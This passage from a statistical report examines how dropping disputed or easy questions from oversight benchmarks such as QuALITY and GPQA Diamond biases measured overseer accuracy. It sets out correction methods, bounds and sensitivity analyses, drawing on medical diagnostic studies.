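A margin of 2 points requires 142 adjudications, or 91 after allowing for the small size of the disputed set. Researchers don't know p in advance, but they can cautiously use 0.25, the largest possible value of p(1 − p).

Pang and colleagues rejected 883 of QuALITY's 7,620 questions, or 11.6%. If adjudicators could settle just 100 of these, chosen at random, the rejected questions would add at most 1.1 points of uncertainty either way to the estimate of full accuracy. Some were rejected because readers thought they had no single best answer, and adjudicators may not be able to supply one.

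Once the answer to a disputed question is known through adjudication, researchers can reuse the question to score unaided overseers, assisted overseers and fresh experts. The table shows the average result expected at each stage in the example, using the assistant that raises overseers' accuracy from 80% to 90% on clear questions and leaves it unchanged on contested ones.

| Questions used | Unaided | Assisted | Fresh experts | Gap (points) | Share of gap closed |
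|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed questions only | 72.1% | 79.3% | 83.4% | 11.3 | 64% |
| With adjudicated disputes | 69.3% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 10.3 | 58% |
| With adjudicated disputes and a sample of agreed questions | 70.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 11.0 | 55% |

Adding the disputed questions brings both overseer scores and the share of the gap closed nearer to their true values, but it moves the measured gap further from the true 11 points. The gap on the agreed questions was nearly right only because two errors offset each other, and adjudicating disputes removes only one of them, the loss of disputed questions.

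### Checking the agreed questions

The remaining error comes from agreed questions on which both validators were wrong. The example has 65.5 of these on average, and their wrong keys lower the overseers' count of correct answers by a net 7.3 in 1,000. Trusting the key therefore makes the overseers' measured accuracy about 0.7 percentage points too low.

Researchers can remove this bias by adjudicating a random sample of the agreed questions as well. They score the overseer on each sampled question twice, first against the key and then against the adjudicated answer. They then add the average change from the first score to the second to the overseer's score on all 751 questions.

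Adjudicating a small sample of the agreed questions removes the bias on average but adds a lot of noise. With a sample of 50, the part of the estimate that comes from agreed questions has a margin of error of about 6.1 points, and the whole estimate has one of about 7.0. A plain random sample of 100 adjudicated questions that ignored the validators' answers would have a margin of 9.0. Researchers who only want to measure the overseers' accuracy would do better here to accept the 0.7-point bias, unless they can adjudicate more than half of the agreed questions.

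In a real test, though, they would not know that the bias was only 0.7 points. If the experts shared every error, the key would be wrong on 190 of the 1,000 questions. A random sample of 50 would include about nine or ten of those, enough to reveal the problem, provided the adjudicators did not make the same mistakes.

The sample matters more for the experts' score. When two validators disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on the 249 disputed questions is 50%, and this can be known without adjudication. Trusting the key on the other 751 would put the validators' accuracy at 0.751 × 100 + 0.249 × 50 = 87.6%, which is 6.6 points too high. If the validators were right on 91.3% of the sampled questions they agreed on, the estimate becomes 0.751 × 91.3 + 0.249 × 50 = 81%, the true value. Researchers can therefore use validators'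 answers to measure expert accuracy as long as they count all the questions and check some of the agreed ones.

### Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

The check on the agreed questions is an example of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many easily obtained labels (here, the key) with a few more reliable ones (here, adjudication). The method scores every question with the key, estimates the average error in those scores from a random subset that is also adjudicated, and subtracts it.

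A version called design-based supervised learning also uses a statistical model to predict each outcome. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the overseer is right on a question, and that adjudicators check one question in five. If they don't check the question, it counts as 0.7. If they do, it counts as 0.7 + 5 × (1 − 0.7) = 2.2 when the overseer was right and 0.7 + 5 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.8 when the overseer was wrong. These values are correct on average, because the expected value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1 when the overseer is right and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−2.8) = 0 when the overseer is wrong.

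The same would be true if the model had predicted 10% or 99%, because only the random choice of questions matters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of models that label online comments, states that a labeller that knows the right answers and tries to mislead can force researchers to buy more expert labels but cannot bias the estimate. This holds only if every item has a known, positive chance of getting an expert label. An expert-agreement filter gives disputed questions no such chance, but adjudicating a random sample of them restores it.

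Cheap labels can also come from a model that grades answers in place of an expert. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the resulting accuracy estimate with a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the AI's answers are right, the grader accepts 60%, which overstates the AI's accuracy by 10 points. Subtracting the 30% and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 50%. The correction is less reliable when the grader accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, because the divisor is then small and magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

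Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several corrections on real data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons each from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the choices. They treated a random 10% of the human choices as known, estimated how often people preferred one model, and repeated this 1,000 times with new random splits.

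| Method | How often the 90% interval contained the truth | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | From 0% to almost always, depending on the case | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly over 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned and efficient versions | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

The efficient version uses the same idea as Begg and Greenes but replaces the two test results with the grader's two verdicts. A Rogan–Gladen interval with a width of 0.76 to 0.96 is useless for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

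The graders' labels do not seem to have saved any expert work here, however. The 41 to 49 human choices alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the standard formula, which is no wider than the interval from the best correction. Some of these graders were little better than chance. The corrections removed the graders' bias, but the grades contained too little information to make the estimate more precise.

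Choi and colleagues found that even accurate graders often don't reduce the number of human labels needed. They tested 56 pairings of one model's answers with another model as grader on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Using a grader required fewer human labels than a plain random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings on a test that combines text with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. A grader that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right, but it does little to identify the wrong ones. These comparisons use a correction of the Rogan–Gladen type, the least efficient kind. Tuned methods can reduce the weight on a poor grader to almost nothing, so in large samples they should do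 no worse than the human labels alone.

Choi and colleagues had more success using easily obtained information, the model's stated confidence, to decide which answers people should check. They divided GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions into groups by confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it only sorts the answers. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 checked answers, spread over the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error (the root mean square over 5,000 simulated audits) was 2.46 points. Splitting the 200 equally between the groups raised it to 4.56 points, because the high-confidence group, which held most of the answers, got too few of the checks. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence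 reduced the error only slightly with proportional allocation and increased it with equal allocation.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reach a similar conclusion from three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. They recommend grouping the items by an automatic score, having people label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the labels with the right weights. With ten groups, adding the best fixed correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Giving more labels to some groups sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the scores were confident on items where people disagreed. Researchers also have to count any pilot labels used to plan the allocation as part of the labelling budget.

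Cheap labels can help much more when the quantity being estimated is complicated and expert labels are very scarce. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 reasoning steps in solutions to maths problems, and used design-based supervised learning to estimate how features of a step, such as its type and position, relate to whether it is sound. With 200 expert labels, the average error in the estimated coefficients was 6.09 using those labels alone and 0.84 using them together with GPT-5-mini's grades. By about 1,200 expert labels, the advantage had disappeared. An oversight test that needs only one accuracy figure has less to gain, but one that compares many subjects or types of question might gain a similar amount.

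On some questions, no single expert may be able to give the answer, but an expert may still be able to rule one out. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use the example of a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Their method assigns a specialist to each of a question's K options. It picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether that option is correct. If the answer is no, researchers record whether the AI avoided the option. Let q be the share of these questions on which it did. Its accuracy is then:

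(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. At that accuracy, it takes almost four of these partial labels to match the precision of one full answer. The same formula would work for an overseer's choices on disputed questions, as long as each option has a specialist who can judge it. The method doesn't help on questions with two options, because ruling out one reveals the answer.

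All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Murugaboopathy and colleagues warn that if the experts are consistently biased in one direction, the corrected estimate will be biased the same way, and the method can't detect it. The number of experts behind each label can also change what researchers are measuring. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the estimated risk ratio for contagion between comments was about 1.63 when one rater supplied each expert label and 2.39 when all the raters did.

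## The case that it cannot be recovered from a filtered set

The corrections described so far all use something besides the retained set, such as the dropped questions, the validators' votes or new expert decisions. People who download a published test often have none of these. For some filters, the standard correction does not work even when the records are complete.

### When the filter selects on the truth

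The Begg–Greenes correction allows the chance of verification to depend on the overseer's verdict, but assumes that it doesn't depend on the truth among questions with the same verdict. Filtering for questions that a non-expert fails breaks this assumption completely if that non-expert is also the overseer being scored, because the filter then keeps a question only when the overseer's verdict differs from the truth.

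Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is correct on 500 questions and B on the other 500. An overseer is right on 70% of each group, and researchers keep only the 300 questions the overseer gets wrong.

| | Overseer chose A | Overseer chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 500 | 500 |
| Kept, A is correct | 0 | 150 |
| Kept, B is correct | 150 | 0 |
| Dropped | 350 | 350 |

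Treat a choice of A as a positive test and "A is correct" as the disease. The correction then goes as follows:

1. Where the overseer chose A, A is correct on none of the 150 kept questions, so p₁ = 0.
2. Where the overseer chose B, A is correct on all 150 kept questions, so p₀ = 1.
3. Sensitivity is n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀) = 0 ÷ (0 + 500) = 0.
4. Specificity is n₀(1 − p₀) ÷ (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁)) = 0 ÷ (0 + 500) = 0.

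The corrected accuracy is 0% for an overseer who was right 70% of the time, and it would also be 0% for one who was right 99% of the time, provided that person made at least one mistake of each kind. Inverse probability weighting fails too, because the retained set contains no right answers to weight. Multiple imputation fitted to the retained questions would model the overseer as always wrong.

Zhou's extension of the correction, which allows for selection on the truth, doesn't help here. Its central quantity, adapted to this case, is how many times as likely the filter is to keep a question that the overseer gets right as one that the overseer gets wrong. Call this ratio k. For any filter:

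odds of being right on all questions = odds of being right on the retained set ÷ k

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Here the odds on the retained set and k are both zero, so dividing one by the other gives 0 ÷ 0, which could be anything.

Researchers who know how many questions they started with don't need a correction. The overseer got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, so it was right on 70%. The researchers needed an answer key for all 1,000 questions to run the filter, so they once had this figure. It can't be recovered only by someone who has just the 300 questions.

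Most oversight tests score fresh overseers, which makes the problem smaller. Suppose one non-expert validator and a fresh overseer both have accuracy a, and let ρ be the correlation between their successes. It is 0 if one person's success tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail on the same questions. On the questions that the validator got wrong, the fresh overseer's expected score is:

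a × (1 − ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the validator's and the overseer's errors. If it is 0, the filter does no harm, and if it is 1, the overseer scores zero. In the invented test of 600 clear and 400 contested questions, both people find the contested questions harder, which makes ρ about 0.07. The validator fails 120 clear questions and 180 contested ones, and the fresh overseer scores 65% on those 300, compared with 70% on the full test. Researchers need ρ to correct the score, but they cannot estimate it from a set that includes no questions the validator got right. If ρ were 0.2, a score of 65% would imply a true accuracy of 81%.

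The correlation is probably above zero in QuALITY, which labeled questions HARD based on the failures of readers given 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues found that new readers with unlimited time matched the key on 89.1% of HARD questions and 97.0% of the others. Their best model scored 46% on HARD questions, and their figures imply about 64% on the rest. Even a model that saw only the questions and options did worse on HARD questions, scoring 38% against about 48%. Some of the human shortfall may come from wrong answer keys, since this kind of filter tends to select questions that have them.

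### Difficulty that nobody recorded

An expert-agreement filter doesn't use the overseer's verdict, so it can't produce a corrected accuracy of zero. But the features that make experts disagree, such as a misleading passage or a long chain of reasoning, probably also cause overseers to make mistakes. If nobody recorded those features, the answers are missing not at random.

Reweighting recovered the true 70% in the invented test because the writers had labelled every question correctly as clear or contested. If their labels were right only 80% of the time, they would label 560 questions clear and 440 contested. The filter would keep 476 of those labelled clear, and overseers would be right on 77.8% of them. It would keep 275 of those labelled contested, and overseers would be right on 64.9% of them. The corrected figure would be 0.56 × 77.8 + 0.44 × 64.9 = 72.1%. The uncorrected figure is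 73.1%, so reweighting would remove less than a third of the error.

Real records may do worse. Pang and colleagues found no relation between a question's difficulty and its type, such as "what" or "why". Their raters hardly agreed on how much of the text a question required (agreement score 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Raters called 92.8% of HARD questions answerable and unambiguous, against 95.1% of the others, while fresh readers' error rate was more than three times as high on HARD questions.

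The validators' votes should be more informative, but the way QuALITY paid them may have made them less so. Untimed readers earned an extra $0.50 for each question on which their answer and their rating of the question's clarity both matched the majority. This rewards readers for guessing what others will choose, so a vote can be unanimous even when some readers had doubts. The team also dismissed 11 workers for low accuracy, measured against the majority answer, and replaced their responses from that round.

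Recording more information does not always reduce the bias. Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, simulated a health study in which the chance that an outcome was missing depended on the outcome itself. Methods that ignored this dependence produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth only 7% to 48% of the time. Adding variables that predicted the missing values made the bias worse. The simulation estimated the effect of an exposure on health, so its figures don't carry over to overseer accuracy, but it shows that adding grouping variables may not reduce the bias.

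### Questions with no chance of being kept

A rule that requires unanimity never keeps a disputed question. Inverse probability weighting would have to give such a question a weight of 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The invented test seemed to avoid this problem because each contested question had a 52% chance of passing before the validators answered it. This assumes that disagreements happen by chance, so another pair of experts could easily have agreed on the same question. But some questions may divide any pair of experts. Suppose this is true of the 192 contested questions on which the validators disagreed, and that overseers get only 40% of them right instead of 55%. True accuracy is then 67.1%, but the retained set would be unchanged, and reweighting it by type would still give 70%.

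Medical researchers face the same difficulty when doctors verify nobody who tested negative. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Hajivandi and colleagues for this situation. It requires only an estimate of the disease rate among all patients. The study's data set a minimum for that rate but don't show how many negative patients have the disease, so the estimate has to rely mostly on prior information. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, about 100 of the 200 who tested positive had the disease. Sensitivity is therefore 100/140, or 71%, if researchers assume an overall disease rate of 14%, but 50% if they assume a rate of 20%.

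Naaktgeboren and colleagues conclude that analytical solutions are "no substitute for complete data", and that in some studies no approach removes the bias, even if researchers anticipated it. Experts can adjudicate a random sample of the disputed questions to give those questions a chance of inclusion again, but this adds new data, so the set is no longer only a filtered one.

### Questions that nobody published or wrote

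QuALITY's training, development and test portions contain only the 6,737 questions that passed. The paper reports 883 rejected questions, but readers can't run an overseer on them without obtaining them from the team.

Even the full set of 7,620 questions is not a neutral sample of questions about stories and articles. Writers earned $12.50 per text and won a $1.20 bonus on an average of 4.2 of every ten questions, so bonuses made up more than a quarter of their pay. Between rounds, they learned which wrong options had tempted readers most. The team dropped two writers whose questions too rarely met its criteria. It also stopped using conversation transcripts as texts after trying 12, because writers found it very difficult to write hard questions about them.

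No one has a list of the questions that writers thought of and rejected, so neither weighting nor adjudication can recover them. Their absence affects claims about reading questions in general, or about the questions people ask AI systems, but not the work of researchers who define the target distribution as the questions that QuALITY's writers submitted.

### Inconclusive verdicts

Partial verification may be the wrong comparison for an expert-agreement filter. Unverified patients never had the reference standard, but the validating experts examined every question and failed to settle some. A disputed question is more like a patient whose biopsy was inconclusive. Doctors may skip a biopsy on an ordinary patient to save money, whereas an inconclusive result usually reflects something about the patient.

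Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on the subject. They warn that excluding patients with unclear results leaves only those who clearly do or do not have the condition, so researchers may overestimate the test's accuracy.

Safarika, Wacker and colleagues (2021), in *A 29-mRNA host response test from blood accurately distinguishes bacterial and viral infections*, applied something close to an expert-agreement filter to patients. They tested InSep, a blood test of gene activity, on 397 people who came to Greek emergency departments with signs of infection. Three specialists independently judged from each patient's records whether the infection was bacterial or viral, and reached a consensus on only about 26% of patients. The team calculated the tests' accuracy first on those patients, then on everyone,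 giving each disputed patient the diagnosis that the specialists leaned towards. The table shows the area under the curve for detecting bacterial infections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Blood test | Patients with a consensus | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| InSep | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Procalcitonin | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| C-reactive protein | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| White blood cell count | 0.78 | 0.70 |

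Part of the fall comes from the labels, because a forced verdict on a disputed patient is often wrong. If InSep worked equally well on every patient and the wrong labels were unrelated to its scores, about a fifth of the labels in each group would have to be wrong to pull 0.94 down to 0.76. That error rate is possible for patients on whom three specialists disagreed. The study therefore can't separate the test's errors from the specialists', and its figure for all patients may be too low, even though its figure for the agreed patients is too high.

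The ranking of the tests changed as well. InSep led procalcitonin by 0.06 among patients on whom the specialists agreed, but trailed it by 0.01 among all patients. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, and the specialists had seen the procalcitonin results, which may have biased their verdicts towards that test. Still, the loss of InSep's lead counts against the claim that filtering leaves comparisons between tests intact.

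This kind of filter is not unusual in medicine. In *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever*, three paediatricians classified each patient, and the investigators left the indeterminate cases out of the accuracy figures.

Filtering does much less harm when experts dispute few cases. In *Validation of SeptiCyte RAPID to Discriminate Sepsis from Non-Infectious Systemic Inflammation*, Balk, Esper and colleagues (2024) evaluated a blood test on 419 intensive care patients. A panel of three doctors left 41 of the patients (9.8%) undecided. The test's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.85 whether it was judged against unanimous verdicts, majority verdicts or verdicts forced for every patient. QuALITY's validators rejected a similar share of questions, 11.6%. GPQA Diamond omits 56% of its questions, though some of those were left out only for being too easy.

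A larger review, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006), compared the diagnostic odds ratios of 487 studies of medical tests. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had ratios 4.9 times as high as other studies did, but there were only five such studies and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. Studies that did not enrol eligible patients consecutively had ratios 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1.

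Rutjes and colleagues suggest that excluding complicated patients raises a test's measured accuracy and that excluding clear-cut ones lowers it. An expert-agreement filter similarly excludes complicated questions, and a non-expert-failure filter excludes clear-cut ones.

Partial verification, by contrast, had no consistent effect in their data, with odds ratios 1.1 times as high (interval 0.7 to 1.7). The example of 1,000 patients shows why. The diagnostic odds ratio is 19 both before and after the Begg–Greenes correction, because verification that depends only on the test result raises sensitivity and lowers specificity by amounts that cancel in the ratio. The changes do not cancel in this way when cases are selected by how clear they are. However, these comparisons are crude, since studies that sampled their patients at random, which should be harmless, also had odds ratios 1.7 times as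 high (interval 0.9 to 3.2).

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who don't want to assume anything about the dropped questions can still report a lower bound that counts them all as wrong and an upper bound that counts them all as right. In the invented test, the overseers' bounds are 54.9% and 79.8% when the retained questions are scored against the truth. The 24.9-point gap between them equals the share of questions that the filter dropped, so testing more overseers doesn't narrow it.

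Fresh readers scored 93.5% on the questions QuALITY retained, so their accuracy on all the questions written for it could be anywhere from 82.7% to 94.3%, a range of 11.6 points. These bounds assume that every rejected question has a right answer and that the answer keys for the retained questions are right, and wrong keys would widen the range.

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* applies the lower bound to an AI system. The study compared the model with reference software on intensive care patients and excluded 17 for whom the software listed no interaction in its two most serious categories. The model agreed with the software on 55 of the remaining 84 patients, or 65.5%. Counting the 17 as disagreements lowers this to 54.5%, while counting them as agreements, which the study did not do, would raise it to 71.3%.

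Bounds on the oversight gap can be too wide to be useful. In the invented test, fresh experts are right on about 92 more of the retained questions than overseers are. The gap would be −15.7 points if experts were wrong and overseers right on all 249 dropped questions, and 34.1 points if the reverse were true. The true gap is 11 points. Using the validators as the experts narrows the range to between 1.2 and 26.1 points, because checking the agreed questions is enough to determine the validators' overall accuracy, which is 81%.

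When two protocols are compared, the worst case is that the one trailing on the retained questions gets every dropped question right and the other gets them all wrong. The leader then stays ahead on the full set only if its lead on the retained set is larger than the dropped share divided by the retained share. That threshold is 13 percentage points for QuALITY and 33 for the invented test. It is 126 for GPQA Diamond, and since a lead cannot exceed 100 points, no lead could be large enough there or on any other test that drops more than half of its questions.

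The bounds also can't show that a filter has distorted a score, because an overseer's accuracy on the retained set always falls inside them. In Alonzo's heart example, by contrast, the bounds did show that the uncorrected figures were distorted.

### Stating an assumption

The worst case is usually absurd, since no real overseer gets every disputed question wrong. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers state an assumption about the dropped questions and report how the result changes with it. Let δ be the overseer's accuracy on the retained questions minus their accuracy on the dropped ones. Then:

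accuracy on all questions = accuracy on the retained set − (share dropped) × δ

The table applies this to an overseer who scores 75% on the retained set of each test.

| Test | Share dropped | δ = 0 | δ = 10 points | δ = 20 points | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, whole set | 11.6% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 66%–78% |
| Invented test | 24.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 56%–81% |
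| GPQA Diamond | 55.8% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 63.8% | 33%–89% |

In the invented test, δ is 12.4 points. For Diamond, even the sign of δ is unclear, because the filters removed both disputed questions, on which overseers probably do worse, and easy ones, on which they do better.

Researchers can also calculate how different the results on the rejected questions would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Suppose debate leads consultancy by 10 points on the retained set of QuALITY. Consultancy would have to lead by 76 points on the 883 rejected questions to draw level overall, which is hard to believe. If debate had the same lead on Diamond, consultancy would need to lead by only 7.9 points on the rejected questions. A comparison on a lightly filtered set can therefore be quite secure even though the worst-case bounds would not guarantee it.

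If a test's builders did not publish how many questions they dropped, a researcher can use the ratio k instead of δ. Overseers in the invented test have odds of 2.71 on the retained set (73.1 ÷ 26.9), and dividing these odds by k gives their odds on the full set. A researcher who believes the filter is between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to keep a question that overseers get right as one they get wrong would put the overseers' true accuracy between 64% and 73%. The actual ratio is 1.16, which gives 70%.

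Results can depend heavily on such choices. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed 26 studies of heart scans, some of which were unreadable. Its statistical model gave estimates close to those obtained by excluding the unreadable scans, while a stricter approach that counted them against the test gave lower estimates. The missing results were from the index test, so the nearest equivalent in an oversight test is a judge who gives no answer.

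Kawabata and colleagues distinguish two ways to report a sensitivity analysis. A deterministic analysis lists the result for each value of the assumption, as in the table, but not how likely each value is. A probabilistic analysis gives the assumption a probability distribution. If researchers consider every δ from 0 to 20 points equally likely in the invented test, the central estimate is 70.6%, with a 95% interval from 68.2% to 73.0% before allowing for sampling error.

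In their simulations, the simplest probabilistic method, which draws values from the distribution and averages over them, worked well when the distribution was reasonably accurate and precise. When the distribution was very vague, this method did no better than ignoring the problem, but a fully Bayesian method, which can rule out assumptions that conflict with the data, still removed most of the bias. A filtered set contains no answers to the dropped questions, so the Bayesian method can exclude only values of δ that would put accuracy below 0% or above 100%. The distribution for δ therefore has to come from tests that scored overseers on the kinds of questions that filters discard.

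## How much accuracy differs on discarded questions

None of the oversight experiments described so far scored overseers on the questions its filter removed. If overseers are about as accurate on those questions as on the retained ones, filtering hardly matters. The evidence on the size of any difference is indirect, and each measurement is relevant to only one part of the problem.

### Easy and hard questions in QuALITY

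QuALITY has trusted keys for both its HARD questions and its EASY ones, those without the HARD label, so we can directly compare accuracy on the questions that the non-expert-failure filter keeps and discards. Pang and colleagues gave new readers 367 questions from 20 randomly chosen texts, and the readers' majority vote matched the key on 97.0% of EASY questions and 89.1% of HARD ones. An experimenter who uses only HARD questions therefore drops questions on which the majority vote of careful readers is about 8 points more accurate.

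The percentages imply that the sample had about 204 EASY and 163 HARD questions, with about 6 and 18 mismatches respectively. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points for the difference, which should be somewhat wider because the questions come from only 20 texts. Some of the difference may also come from the type of text, since science fiction and other stories from Project Gutenberg supply 75% of all QuALITY questions but 82% of the HARD ones.

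Both figures are for three readers voting, and a single reader would do worse. If readers err independently, each must be right about 80% of the time for their vote to be right 89.1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help and each reader is also right 89.1% of the time. One careful reader's accuracy on HARD questions is probably between about 80% and 89.1%.

In the same data, keeping only HARD questions widens the gap between a weak overseer and experts by about 4 points, if we treat Pang and colleagues' best model as the overseer and the readers as the experts. The model scored 55.4% on all questions, 46.7% on HARD ones and about 64% on EASY ones, which puts it 38 points behind the readers overall, 42 behind on HARD questions and 33 behind on EASY ones. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, by contrast, choosing questions that a non-expert failed narrowed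 the gap between fresh raters. The gap widens in QuALITY because hurried readers tend to fail on questions that are also hard for the model, while careful readers still get most of them right.

QuALITY offers no such comparison for the expert-agreement filter, because Pang and colleagues report no accuracy for the 883 rejected questions. They could have had readers of the 20 sampled texts answer the rejected questions too. Writers produced 20 questions for each text, so those texts must have started with about 400 questions, of which about 33 failed the checks. Readers who had just finished a text could have answered its one or two rejected questions in a few minutes. Without an answer key, their answers would not have given an accuracy figure, but they would have shown whether new readers also disagree about those questions or whether the original disagreement was partly chance.

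### The expert ceiling on strictly filtered questions

Khan and colleagues borrowed the 89% as the ceiling for their human judges, who reached 88% with debate. Because their filter was stricter, a new panel of three readers would probably score above 89%. But the judges in the experiment worked alone, and a single reader does worse than a panel. The ceiling for one expert on these questions could therefore be above or below 89%, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of how much of the gap debate closed.

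Reanalyzing Pang and colleagues' 367 questions could narrow this down. Splitting the HARD ones by whether the original readers were unanimous would show how well new readers do on questions like those Khan and colleagues kept and on questions like those they dropped. It would also be the first measurement of how an expert-agreement filter affects expert accuracy in this set.

The judges were also selected. Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21 after a test phase. To avoid using the answer key, they chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were. People who agree with their peers are probably more accurate than people who don't, so the 88% may be higher than the original 30 would have scored. The judges' 60% without debate and 78% with consultancy may be higher for the same reason, so the effect on the comparison between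 protocols is harder to guess.

On GPQA Diamond, new experts scored much lower than the validators whose answers had decided which questions stayed. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article quoted by the website Human Progress. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the company's o1 model beat them with a score of 77.3%. OpenAI later used 70% as the expert baseline.

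So new experts got about three in ten of the "agreed" questions wrong. Errors in the key can explain only a small part of this. The best model on Vals AI's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored 95.45%, equivalent to missing 9 of the 198 questions. If the key were wrong on many more than that, the model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key. It could have learned those answers in training, since the set has been public since 2023, but the expert review in *FindTheFlaws* also cast doubt on only seven questions. Most of the recruits' errors were probably real. Some recruits may have answered questions outside their speciality, which would make 70% too low for a specialist.

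The share of the gap that assistance appears to close depends on the ceiling chosen. OpenAI compares the new experts' 70% with GPT-4's 39% in 2023, a gap of 31 points. The gap between GPT-4 and validators with a perfect score would be 61 points. If assistance had raised GPT-4 to 60%, it would have closed 68% of the first gap and 34% of the second.

The 70% gives no information about the 250 questions left out of Diamond, but the breakdown by subject shows how easily a change in the mix of questions can move a score. o1 scored 92.8% on physics and 64.7% on chemistry, so a filter that replaced a tenth of the test's questions, all chemistry, with physics questions would raise its overall score by 2.8 points.

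Models have since overtaken the experts on GPQA, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls "clearly saturated". The original sandwiching design needs a model that does worse than experts, so it can now use GPQA only with older or weaker models.

### Participants whom the team left out

When researchers drop people instead of questions, they sometimes report enough to calculate the effect. Bowman and colleagues removed one high scorer from each task. Without help, these people got 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Including them raises the unaided average by 5.4 points on MMLU, from 57.2% to (4 × 57.2 + 84) ÷ 5 = 62.6%, and by 8.1 points on QuALITY, from 48.6% to 56.7%.

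The effect on uplift depends on how well the two excluded people did with the model's help. The table's figures are calculated as if the help made no difference to them, using the expert estimates that Bowman and colleagues cite (90% for MMLU and 93.5% for QuALITY).

| | MMLU, four people | MMLU, all five | QuALITY, four people | QuALITY, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 57.2% | 62.6% | 48.6% | 56.7% |
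| Assisted accuracy | 75.4% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| Uplift (points) | 18.2 | 14.6 | 28.2 | 22.6 |
| Oversight gap (points) | 32.8 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 36.8 |
| Share of gap closed | 55% | 53% | 63% | 61% |

The uplift falls by a fifth, but the share of the gap closed hardly changes, because someone who is already close to expert level adds little to either the gap or the uplift. This result depends on the scores assumed for the two people. If they had trusted the model too much and only matched its best scores (65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY), the uplift would be 10.9 points on MMLU and 18.1 on QuALITY, and the share of the gap closed would be 40% and 49%.

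Two exceptional participants out of ten are too few to estimate precisely how common such people are, because that result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 3% to 56%. The lower baseline suits a study of people who need the model's help, and the higher one suits a claim about people in general.

### What selecting on failure does to keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models, not overseers. Its builders used a version of the non-expert-failure filter with models in place of the non-experts, so it shows on a large scale what this kind of filter does to an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 questions succeeded, and after expert review 2,500 made up the final set. The builders did not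 expect reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind an answer.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to biology, then checked the biology and chemistry questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. Phan and colleagues later ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two groups' figures may therefore come from how each counted disagreements.

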